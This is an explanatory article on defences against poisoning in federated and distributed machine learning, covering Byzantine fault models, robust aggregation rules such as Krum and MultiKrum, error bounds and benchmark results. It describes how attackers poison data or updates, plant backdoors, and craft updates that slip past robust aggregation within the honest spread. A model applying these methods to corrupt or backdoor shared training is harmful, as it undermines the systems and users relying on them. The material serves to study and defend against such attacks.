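# Goals and guarantees of defences against poisoning in collaborative machine learning

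## What poisoning is and what a defence can promise

In collaborative machine learning, many parties train one model, each doing a share of the computation. The parties may be machines in a single datacentre with access to the same dataset, or they may be phones, hospitals or banks that each keep their data to themselves. The second case is usually called federated learning, a term that dates from 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's recogniser for the phrase "Hey Siri" as everyday examples. In either case, whoever runs the project depends on contributions from machines that may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. Poisoning is the corruption of those contributions during training, usually to ruin the model or to make it misbehave in a chosen way.

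A defence can aim to detect the corruption, to produce a good model despite it, or to identify who was responsible. Achieving one of these goals usually doesn't guarantee the others, and a few simple calculations show why.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in rounds. Avent and colleagues split a typical round into five steps. First, a server selects the participants. Second, it sends them the current parameters and a training program. Third, each participant runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The update is either a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error on that data changes with each parameter, or the change in the parameters after several steps of training. Fourth, the server combines the updates into one, usually by averaging. Fifth, it applies the combined update to the model. Federated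 training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

A participant is a worker if it processes data the server assigned to it, and a client if it trains on its own private data. There are n participants, of which at most f may be malicious. The aggregation rule is the function that turns n updates into one.

Averaging gives each participant far more power than its share of the work would suggest. Suppose the model has a single parameter and there are five participants. Four are honest and send 3, 4, 4 and 5. An honest fifth might send 4 as well, and the average would be 4. But suppose the fifth wants the average to be −10. Five updates with an average of −10 have to add up to −50, the honest ones add up to 16, so the fifth sends −66. Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and the same sum works for each of them separately. Blanchard, El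 Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every aggregation rule that is a weighted sum of the updates Vᵢ with non-zero weights λᵢ. The last participant gets any result U it likes by sending

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Changing the weights therefore does not help unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires already knowing who the attacker is. The attacker needs to know the other updates to make the result exactly −10, but without that knowledge it can still ruin the round by sending a million.

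A server could spot and discard an update of −66 next to 3, 4, 4 and 5. But Avent and colleagues point out that malicious clients that can see the model or the honest updates may be able to give their own updates a similar size and spread, which makes them hard to detect.

### Bad data and bad updates

In data poisoning, an attacker alters its training data and then runs the training program exactly as the server asked. In update poisoning, often called a gradient attack in the literature, the attacker alters the update it sends to the server and need not have trained on anything. Either attack may aim to lower the model's overall accuracy or to plant a backdoor, which is a specific error in an otherwise good model. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds.

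Researchers usually study update poisoning under the Byzantine fault model, which makes worst-case assumptions about faulty participants. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which an army's generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". In training, a Byzantine participant may send any numbers, may know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and may collude with other Byzantine participants. This behaviour need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of their work on averaging, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local data alongside deliberate attacks. A guarantee against Byzantine participants is attractive because it covers all of these causes.

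Such a guarantee also covers data poisoning, because training on poisoned data and sending the result is one way of choosing an update, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) observes. A data poisoner can send only updates that some dataset would produce, but *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions it can do as much harm as an attacker who can send any update. The paper studies personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and all users share a global one. It assumes that each user's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, and that the algorithm will learn the preferred model of any honest user who supplies enough data. Then, for any target model, a gradient attack that settles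 down over time can drive the global model to the target if and only if some dataset can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes.

The proof gives an explicit attack. The attacker first finds a fixed local model that would pull the global model to the target if the attacker pretended to hold it. The attacker then generates random inputs, labels them with this fake model, and submits enough of them for the algorithm to learn it. The algorithm learns the fake model for the same reason it would learn an honest user's.

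The equivalence is looser for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) started from a malicious gradient and searched for images whose own gradients were as close to it as possible. On a standard image-classification task, they reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing, in the most extreme case by poisoning 1% of the data. Their attacker knew the current parameters and could make new poison at every step, which is much more than most poisoners can do. Even so, poisoned data was less effective overall than plain gradient attacks. An image in that task has 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the model has parameters.

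The gap between data poisoning and Byzantine participants also appears with convex losses when the model is judged on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the trained model's loss can shift when a single honest training example changes, which limits the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. For one of the best known aggregation rules, data poisoning adds a term proportional to f/(n−f) to this shift. Byzantine participants add one proportional to √(f/(n−f)), which is larger because the fraction is below 1. The result holds when f is at least a third of n and not too close to half; the paper has no strong lower bound for smaller f. The difference arises largely because a Byzantine participant can watch the training and change its behaviour when it sees a particular honest update,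 whereas the paper's poisoner has to choose a dataset before training starts.

So the two attacks can do comparable harm, at least in the cases where the theory is complete, but they are not equally easy to detect. Suppose a worker received a batch of data whose gradient is 4 and sent 7. The server has the batch, so it can detect the lie by computing the gradient again or having another machine do so, provided both runs use the same data and the same random choices. Now suppose a client mislabelled its own data, trained on it correctly and sent 7. A second run on the same data gives 7 again, because 7 is the correct gradient for that data. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that such a client can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every computation as asked. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a client ran the program without revealing its data, can't detect this attack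 either, because they verify only the computation.

The server must then judge the data itself, often with nothing to compare it against. In content moderation, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, so a poisoner can always claim that its labels are sincere, and a server that discards every outlier will also discard minority views. In federated learning, the server doesn't normally see the data, so it can't even rerun the program to check whether a participant reported its update truthfully.

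### What copies of the same work reveal

A defence against poisoning can aim for detection, exact recovery, approximate recovery or identification. Detection means establishing that some update or result is corrupted, without necessarily knowing which one or whose it is. Exact recovery means obtaining the same result that the honest participants alone would have produced, and approximate recovery means obtaining a result within a stated distance of it. Identification means naming the participants who caused the corruption. Its characteristic mistake is naming an honest participant as malicious, called a false accusation.

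Suppose a server gives the same batch of data to two workers. Honest workers who run the same program on that batch get the same gradient. If the first worker returns 4 and the second returns 7, the server can detect that at least one is wrong, but it cannot tell which. It receives the same two values whether the true gradient is 4 and the second worker lied or the true gradient is 7 and the first worker lied. Lamport and colleagues make the same argument about a lieutenant whose commander orders him to attack, while a fellow lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander or the fellow lieutenant may be the traitor, and the lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases.

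Now suppose the server gives the batch to three workers and gets back 4, 4 and 7. If at most one of them lies, at least one of the two who sent 4 is honest. Honest workers send the true gradient, so the gradient is 4 and the worker who sent 7 is lying. A single comparison therefore gives the server detection, exact recovery and identification. If two workers may be lying, however, they could have agreed to send 4 when the true gradient was 7, and the server would wrongly accuse the only honest worker.

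This is the logic of error-correcting codes, which Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, developed for the large computing machines of the time. A pair of relay computers at the Aberdeen Proving Ground had 8,900 relays, of which two or three failed per day. The machines detected every failure, but they ran unattended over nights and weekends, when a detected error often halted the computation. Hamming wanted machines that could correct the error and continue.

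The distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ. If any two valid messages are at least d apart, the receiver can detect up to d−1 errors, because that many cannot turn one valid message into another. The receiver can correct up to (d−1)/2 errors, rounded down, because the corrupted message is still closer to the original than to any other valid message. For copied gradients, the valid messages are those in which all copies agree, so d is the number of copies. Two copies can detect one error but not correct it, and three can detect two errors or correct one. In general, it takes f+1 copies to detect f false ones and 2f+1 to correct them. *DRACO* (2018) uses this kind of repetition to recover the true sum of the gradients.

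The same redundancy can correct some errors or detect a larger number, so a designer has to choose how to use it. A server that receives 4, 4 and 7 and takes the majority value is safe against one liar, but not against two who agree. If it instead treats any disagreement as an alarm, without trying to determine the right answer, it is safe against two. Hamming described the same trade-off for codes with d = 5, which can correct two errors, or correct one and detect three, or detect four and correct none.

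Copying is also an inefficient code. Hamming's best-known example protects four binary digits with three extra digits, so it sends 1.75 times as many digits as the message contains, while triple copying sends three times as many. Each extra digit records whether a certain group of positions contains an even or odd number of ones. If the fifth digit of a valid message flips, the results of the three checks, written side by side, are 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error. Locating a wrong binary digit is enough to correct it, since a wrong 0 can only have been a 1. With copied gradients, the server first determines the right value and then identifies the workers who sent something else as the culprits.

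### Three hospitals

The three workers could instead be three hospitals that train on their own patients' records. They send 3.8, 4.3 and 7, and again at most one of them is malicious. The third value stands out, much as it did before. But unlike the workers, the hospitals are not all doing the same work. The third may treat older patients or a rarer form of the disease, and an honest computation on its records may yield exactly 7. The server wants the average over the honest hospitals, which depends on whether the third hospital is honest.

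| Malicious hospital | Average of the honest updates |
|---|---|
| None | 5.03 |
| The one that sent 3.8 | 5.65 |
| The one that sent 4.3 | 5.40 |
| The one that sent 7 | 4.05 |

All four stories fit the three numbers. One of them has no liar, so the server can't tell whether anyone lied. It also can't identify a liar or recover the honest average exactly, because the four stories don't all give the same average. In Hamming's terms, every triple of numbers is a valid message, so changing one number in a triple always produces another valid triple. This means d is 1 and the number of detectable errors is zero.

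Approximate recovery is still possible. If the server announces 4.85, halfway between the lowest and highest candidates, it is at most 0.8 away from the truth, whichever candidate is correct. That bound is specific to these numbers. Had the third hospital sent 700, the candidates would run from 4.05 to 352.15, and any announcement could be wrong by 174 or more. A general promise therefore has to account for heterogeneity, the amount by which honest updates differ among themselves. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring an aggregation rule with a robustness coefficient, κ*, defined as the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates. The smaller the variance, the closer a rule with a given κ* must come to the honest average. If n−f updates agree exactly,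 as with the copied gradients, they form a majority, and any reasonable rule should return their common value.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) gives the corresponding condition for the final model instead of a single round. Suppose that up to f of the n participants may be dishonest. The model that best fits the honest participants' data can be recovered exactly if and only if, within every group of n−f participants, every subgroup of at least n−2f has the same best model as the whole group. With three hospitals and one possible liar, each hospital alone would have to reach the same model as any pair. The condition holds when everyone's data come from the same distribution, which is rare in practice. If the best models of the groups and their subgroups differ by up to ε, some algorithm can get within 2ε of the honest result,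 but no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the largest actual difference.

### Recovering without naming, and naming without recovering

In the example with five participants, the honest updates are 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the server takes the median (the middle value in order of size) instead of the average, the result is 4 whatever the fifth participant sends. The honest average is also 4 here, but the two generally differ. As Blanchard and colleagues observe, if at most f of more than 2f participants are attackers, the median always lies between values that honest participants sent. The server gets a usable result but doesn't learn who lied. An attacker who sends 4.1 is closer to the median than the honest participants who sent 3 and 5, so expelling whoever was farthest from it would remove one of those two.

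Conversely, a late investigation can identify the attacker but leave the model poisoned. Suppose a company releases the classifier that mistakes green cars for birds, then uses the updates it stored during training to identify which client planted the backdoor. The company may have grounds to ban or sue that client, but the released model will keep making the same mistake until someone repairs or retrains it.

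Detection alone may deliver neither. A server that knows only that something is wrong can abort the round, ending it without a result, as some protocols that hide individual updates do. This keeps the corrupted update out of the model, but an attacker who only wants to prevent training can trigger an abort in every round, so that training never finishes.

### What a guarantee has to state

"Resistant to poisoning" has little content as a claim until several things are fixed.

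- The number of malicious participants, as a share of the total. When f is half of n or more, no general guarantee about the trained model is possible, as Boudou and colleagues recall. On open platforms f counts accounts and not people, and accounts are cheap: Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake ones in 2019 alone.
- Whether the data are shared or private. Defences that repeat work generally assume that the server can read the data or hand them around, so they do not carry over directly to federated learning.
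- Who is trusted. Three copies overrule one liar only because an honest server collects them and decides alone. The generals of Lamport and colleagues have no such server, and with ordinary messages more than two-thirds of them must be loyal, which makes four generals for one traitor. Unforgeable signed messages remove that limit.
- The size of the remaining error, and what it is relative to. The assumptions about honest updates belong here too. Avent and colleagues report that several aggregation rules with proofs of robustness did little against poisoning in federated experiments, and they suggest that real learning problems often fail to meet the conditions of the proofs.
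- The probability of failure, and over what period. If a server rechecks one update in ten at random, a worker who cheats once escapes with a probability of 90%. One who cheats fifty times escapes with a probability of about 0.5%.
- The rate of false accusation. A test that wrongly flags one honest update in a thousand sounds careful. Applied to 1,000 phones a round for 500 rounds, it will produce about 500 accusations against honest participants.

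## Krum and MultiKrum: limiting the damage without naming anyone

The median works well on a list of single numbers, but a real update has millions of numbers, and there are several ways to find the middle of a set of points with that many coordinates. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects the update with the closest neighbours. *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), calls it the first algorithm proven to withstand Byzantine participants in this kind of training.

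Krum and its variant MultiKrum offer only approximate recovery. They return a result in every round, whether or not anyone attacked, so they do not detect attacks, and they do not identify attackers either. They assume only that the server is honest and can read every individual update, and that there are at most f attackers, where f is less than n/2. Unlike DRACO, they need no repeated work, so they also suit clients who keep their data private.

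### How the rules work

Krum has four steps.

1. For every pair of updates, the server computes the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences in each parameter.
2. For each update, it finds the n−f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
3. It averages the squared distances to those n−f updates. This average is the update's score.
4. It returns the update with the lowest score, unchanged.

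The server counts n−f neighbours because at least that many participants are honest. If f attackers send nearly identical updates, those updates can be one another's nearest neighbours, but they fill only f of the n−f places. The other n−2f must be honest updates, so an attacker gets a low score only if its update is also close to many honest ones.

MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring updates, usually with m = n−f. Setting m = 1 gives Krum.

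In the earlier example, four honest participants send 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the fifth participant sends −66. With f = 1, each score is an average over four updates. The two 4s score 0.5, the 3 and the 5 score 1.5, and the −66 scores about 3,640. Krum returns 4. MultiKrum with m = 4 drops the −66 and averages the rest, which also gives 4.

The original version of Krum counts one neighbour fewer and requires n to be at least 2f+3. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) points out that this requirement excludes a consortium of four hospitals, even if only one might be malicious. The version above comes from Bareilles and colleagues, whose bounds hold whenever n is more than 2f.

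Two simpler rules work on one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. On the five updates above, the median is 4 and the trimmed mean is 3.67. With many parameters, either rule may combine values from different participants into an update that nobody sent, whereas Krum always returns one participant's update.

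The server does all the extra computation. Krum and MultiKrum compare every pair of updates, so doubling the number of participants roughly quadruples the work. With the median, the work only doubles.

### Why an exclusion is not an accusation

Suppose the fifth participant sends 4.1 instead of −66. Its score is now 0.21, the lowest. The 4s score 0.25, the 5 scores 0.70 and the 3 scores 0.80. Krum therefore returns 4.1, the attacker's update. MultiKrum leaves out the honest participant who sent 3, keeps the attacker, and returns 4.275. Using these choices to judge who is honest would misclassify both the attacker and the participant who sent 3, yet the results are only 0.1 and 0.275 away from the honest average of 4.

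The guarantee concerns the distance between the result and the average of the honest updates, so a rule can meet it while excluding honest participants. Excluding an update only leaves it out for one round and is not an accusation against the participant who sent it.

MultiKrum with m = n−f also excludes exactly f updates every round, even if everyone is honest. With ten honest participants and f = 2, it drops two honest updates per round, or 1,000 over 500 rounds. All 1,000 would be false accusations if exclusion implied guilt, but here it means only that the server averages eight honest updates instead of ten. With the same n and f, the trimmed mean discards more. It drops four of the ten values for every parameter, so an honest participant can expect to lose about 40% of its update.

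Repeated exclusion over many rounds does not prove that a participant is malicious either. Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each split by the institution or region that the records came from. The median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules consistently discounted the participant that sent the most atypical updates. In a heart-disease dataset with four hospitals, that participant was the Swiss hospital, which held 6% of the training data. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to lose influence.

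### The least error that any rule can promise

The robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest variance, makes the promise exact. For an aggregation rule F,

κ*(F) = max ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [ (1/(n−f)) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the updates, S is a group of n−f participants who might be the honest ones, x̄_S is the average of their updates, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The maximum (strictly, the supremum) runs over all possible updates, and over every possible S because the server does not know which group is honest.

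No rule can make κ* smaller than f/(n−2f), as a simple example proves. Suppose n−f participants send 0 and the other f send 1. If the honest participants are exactly those who sent 0, their average and variance are both 0. A rule with a finite κ* must then return 0, because any other answer would make the ratio infinite.

But the f participants who sent 1 may be honest, along with n−2f of those who sent 0, with the remaining f who sent 0 being the attackers. The average of the honest values is then f/(n−f), and their variance is f(n−2f)/(n−f)². The rule receives the same numbers as before, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is f²/(n−f)², which is f/(n−2f) times the variance.

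With n = 10 and f = 2, suppose eight participants send 0 and two send 1. If two of the zeros come from attackers, the honest average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, about 0.33 times the variance.

The server cannot identify the attackers here either. If exactly two of the ten participants are malicious, there are 45 possible pairs of attackers. One pair consists of the two participants who sent 1. In 28 of the other pairs, both of those participants are honest, and in the remaining 16, one of them is. Some pairs may be more plausible than others, but nothing in a single round rules any of them out. The server could conclude that the two who sent 1 are the attackers only if the workers processed the same batch.

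Yi, You and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, give a two-dimensional example with seven honest participants and four malicious ones. In what they call a sneak attack, the malicious updates lie inside the cloud of honest ones and pull the average to one side. In a siege attack, they lie around the outside. In the example, both attacks produce the same set of points and differ only in which points are malicious. Any rule that beats the plain average in one case does worse than the average in the other.

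The plain average remains a poor alternative because a siege can add unlimited error to it, whereas the spread of the honest updates limits the error from a sneak attack. Most rules therefore guard against sieges and accept some harm from sneak attacks.

### How close Krum and MultiKrum come

The proof that Krum stays near the honest average uses the fact that any two groups of n−f participants overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest updates, or their typical distance from their average.

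First, the average squared distance between honest updates is 2σ². An honest update's score is its average squared distance to its n−f nearest neighbours, so it cannot exceed that update's average squared distance to the honest group. Honest scores are therefore at most 2σ² on average. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so the selected update's score is also at most 2σ², even if an attacker sent it.

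Second, the winner's n−f nearest neighbours include at least n−2f honest updates. The winner is close to these, and these are close to the honest average. In the worst case, the typical distances in the two steps are √2·σ and σ, each multiplied by √((n−f)/(n−2f)) because the overlap may contain the least favourable members of both groups. Adding the two distances and squaring gives

κ*(Krum) ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n−f)/(n−2f).

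For MultiKrum with m = n−f, at most f of the averaged updates are malicious, and the honest ones dilute them. This leads to the bound

κ*(MultiKrum) ≤ (n−f)/(n−2f) · ( √((n−2f)/(n−f)) + √(2f/(n−f)) + f/(n−f) )².

Bareilles and colleagues published this in 2026 as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed it as an extension of Krum. Averaging only a few updates doesn't improve the bound. When attackers are rare, the bound starts to fall once m, the number of updates averaged, passes about 17% of n.

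They also found bad cases for each rule, which give lower bounds. The table applies their formulas to two settings.

| Rule | κ* for n = 10, f = 2 | κ* for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.33 | at least 0.13 |
| Krum | 1 to 7.8 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, m = n−f | 1.33 to 4.4 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

The square roots of these figures are distances. With n = 10 and f = 2, Krum's result is at most 2.8 honest standard deviations from the honest average, and MultiKrum's at most 2.1. No rule can guarantee a distance of less than 0.58 honest standard deviations.

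The bad case for Krum with ten participants has six updates at 0 and four at 1. Krum returns 0, the value of the larger group. If two of the zeros came from attackers, the honest updates have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and Krum's squared error is also 0.25. In the bad case for MultiKrum, six honest updates are at 0, two honest updates are at −1, and two attackers send values just below 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than the honest pair at −1, so MultiKrum keeps them and drops the honest pair. It returns almost 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

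MultiKrum's upper bound is better than Krum's, but the two ranges overlap in both settings, and the formulas imply that they overlap for every n and f. Krum may therefore still have the smaller coefficient in some cases. The evidence in favour of MultiKrum is mostly experimental. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it was both more robust than Krum and faster to train.

### From one round to a trained model

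Keeping κ* small in each round leads to a better final model. Ideally, training approaches a point where the gradient of the honest participants' loss is zero, so no small change to the parameters would reduce that loss. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a limit on how far attackers can keep training from such a point. Over many rounds, the average squared gradient falls to at most 90κG², where κ is any upper bound on κ* and G² bounds how much the honest participants' gradients differ because of their data.

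The factor of 90 is probably larger than necessary, but some remaining error of this form is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single parameter. When n = 10 and f = 2 in their example, the best parameter value is −1 for the data of two honest clients and 0 for the data of the other six. The two attackers pretend to have data for which 0 is best and train on it correctly. Eight of the ten updates are then identical in every round, so any rule with a finite κ* has to follow them. If training converges, the parameter ends up at 0. The best value for the eight honest clients together is −0.25, which further training will not reach.

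As with the mislabelled data discussed earlier, rerunning the clients' programs would reveal nothing wrong.

For a neural network, the theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate model. A gradient near zero means that training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen while the model's accuracy is still poor.

### Attacks within the honest spread

A bound measured in standard deviations of the honest updates still lets attackers shift their updates within that range, and the total shift can be large when the model has many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest values for each one have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the whole update is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. If an attacker shifts every parameter by 0.01, each shift looks ordinary on its own, but together they move the update by a distance of 10.

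Zhang and colleagues describe two well-known attacks of this kind. In "A Little Is Enough" (2019), the attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest updates and agree on a small shift that stays within that spread. In inner product manipulation (2020), they send updates that point against the honest average. This works because most guarantees limit the distance between the result and the honest average without ensuring that the two point in the same direction. If the honest average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, a result of −0.2 is well within any of the bounds above, but it moves the model the wrong way. The danger grows late in training, when the average gradient has shrunk but the random differences between clients haven't shrunk with it.

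Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) did the most to establish the practical problem, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They simulated 100 clients, 20 of them controlled by an attacker, and tested Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In every round, the attacker looked for updates that would push the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved. The server had the advantage of knowing how many clients were malicious.

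The table gives the percentage of test examples that neural networks got wrong, first without an attack and then with one. The attacker knew the aggregation rule but could see only the data and updates of its own 20 clients.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
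| Tissue from colorectal cancer | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

There are ten kinds of clothing, so an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. Cruder attacks did much less damage. Mislabelled training data left Krum's error on the digits at 10%, as did random updates resembling the honest ones.

Krum was the most vulnerable of the three on every dataset except the last. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because it adopts a single update, while the other two combine values from several. Krum also favours updates with close neighbours, which colluding clients can provide for one another by submitting similar updates.

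Krum increased the error even when nobody attacked, and the "before" figures include this increase. Without an attack, plain averaging had an error of 4% on the digits and 9% on the tissue images, while Krum had 11% and 29%.

A server watching for a sudden rise in training error would not have detected the attack, because the error kept falling until the model settled. Keeping the rule secret from attackers helped somewhat. In tests on the digits with logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, an attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, but one designed for Krum still raised the median's error from 13% to 18%.

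Fang and colleagues also let the server test each update on a small validation dataset and reject those that increased the loss most. For logistic regression, this removed the effect of the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error from 23% back to 12%. Under the attack on Krum, the error fell only from 72% to 58%.

### Why the guarantees survive these results

None of this refutes the theorems. Fang and colleagues say that the guarantees then available still hold under their attack. Those guarantees were asymptotic, meaning that they gave the rate at which the error shrinks as the data grow but ignored constant factors. For N training examples, errors of 1/√N and 100/√N count as the same rate, although the second is 100 times as large and could make a hospital's model useless.

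The 2026 bounds do include constants, but they are large enough to allow the attack. Krum's upper bound depends only on the ratio of f to n, so it is 7.8 both for 20 attackers among 100 clients and for two among ten. The theorem then allows Krum's result to be 2.8 honest standard deviations away from the honest average in each round. Attackers who use this allowance in the same direction every round can move the model a long way without breaking the bound.

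The attack also works on logistic regression, for which the rules do have guarantees. It raised Krum's error from 14% to 72%, the trimmed mean's from 12% to 23%, and the median's from 13% to 19%. The failures are therefore not explained just by the use of neural networks, which fall outside the assumptions of some of the older theorems. The main weakness is that the error these guarantees allow is too large. A natural response is to reduce either the variance among honest updates or the coefficient that multiplies it in the error bound.

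### Momentum, clipping and mixing

Client momentum reduces the variance. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average m, which it updates in every round by the formula

m ← βm + (1−β)g,

where β is a number just below 1. Honest gradients vary partly because each client computes them on a small random batch of its data, and a running average smooths this out. If the random errors are independent from round to round, β = 0.99 reduces their variance to about 0.5% of its original size and their standard deviation to about 7%. Attackers who want to stay within the honest spread then have much less room.

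Momentum can't remove differences that come from the clients' data, because those persist from round to round. In the convergence results that Yi and colleagues collect for training with momentum, the remaining error shrinks towards zero as training continues if all honest clients' data come from the same distribution. Otherwise, a term proportional to κG² remains.

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced in 2021, makes use of earlier rounds as well. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and measures how far each update is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, then adds the average difference to v:

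v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

If the updates are 3, 4, 4, 5 and −66 and the reference point is 4, the differences are −1, 0, 0, 1 and −70. With τ = 1, clipping changes −70 to −1, and adding the average clipped difference to the reference point gives 3.8. The server excludes nobody, but no participant can move the result by more than τ/n in one clipping step. Another scheme, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, combines clipping with bans.

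A small radius τ slows honest progress, while a large one lets attacks through. Malkani chose τ for each dataset by a procedure fixed in advance, which gave 0.03 for the heart-disease data and 1 for a set of skin images.

Mixing is meant to reduce the coefficient instead. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing every update with the average of its n−f nearest neighbours, including itself, before applying a rule such as Krum. In Krum's bad case above, six updates were at 0 and four at 1, and the honest average was 0.5. Mixing moves the six to 0.25 and the four to 0.5, so Krum returns 0.25 instead of 0. The ratio of squared error to variance falls from 1 to 0.25.

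According to Chen and colleagues, mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ+1)/(n−f). This improves the theoretical guarantee only when attackers are a small share of participants. For one attacker among 100 participants, Krum's upper bound falls from 5.9 to 0.56, but for two among ten it rises from 7.8 to 17.5. Mixing may still help in the second case, as it did in the example, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

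Bucketing, an older method, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies an aggregation rule to the group averages. One attacker can spoil a group's average, so with f attackers the method needs more than 2f groups. Malkani notes that four hospitals cannot form that many.

Yi and colleagues respond to their own dilemma by letting the clients choose between two candidate models. The server prepares one suited to siege attacks and one suited to sneak attacks, and each client tests both on fresh data and votes. With three or more candidates, the honest vote might split and let the attackers' choice win. In a test with 35 clients, 14 of them malicious, and similar data for everyone, the voting method reached at least 61% accuracy under each of six attacks. The lowest accuracy was 20% for centred clipping, 2% for the median and 1% for Krum, all with momentum. Voting gives the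 server information that a single set of updates does not contain, but it requires another exchange of messages in every round. Yi and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for the method to future work.

### How the rules perform in recent tests

Published results tend to make defences look stronger than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 prominent papers and found that about 30% tested their defence only on MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to poison, and about 40% used simplistic attacks. Independent benchmarks are therefore more informative than the papers that introduce each defence.

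The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 17 defences and 15 attacks. The table gives average accuracy (%) under attacks on the updates themselves when each client takes one training step per round. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
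| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| MultiKrum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

Krum and MultiKrum did slightly worse under attack than no defence when clients' data differed. The median did best among the rules in this table that use only the clients' updates. FLTrust did best overall, but it also assumes that the server has its own small, clean dataset, which it uses to compute an update to compare with each client's. Bucketing did worse than the plain average on both datasets.

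MultiKrum does better when clients take several training steps between rounds. With this change, it reached 71.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients held different data, against 57.5% for Krum and 56.8% for the plain average. This supports preferring MultiKrum to Krum, though the size of the gap depends on the setting.

Attacks that hide within the spread of honest updates were less reliable than their reputation suggests. Averaged over all the defences and settings, "A Little Is Enough" reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's formula for the size of its shift, which gave too small a value on CIFAR-10. The method of Fang and colleagues was among the most damaging on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 50.5%, but random noise reduced it to 50.3%, partly because some of the 17 defences handle large,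 crude disturbances badly.

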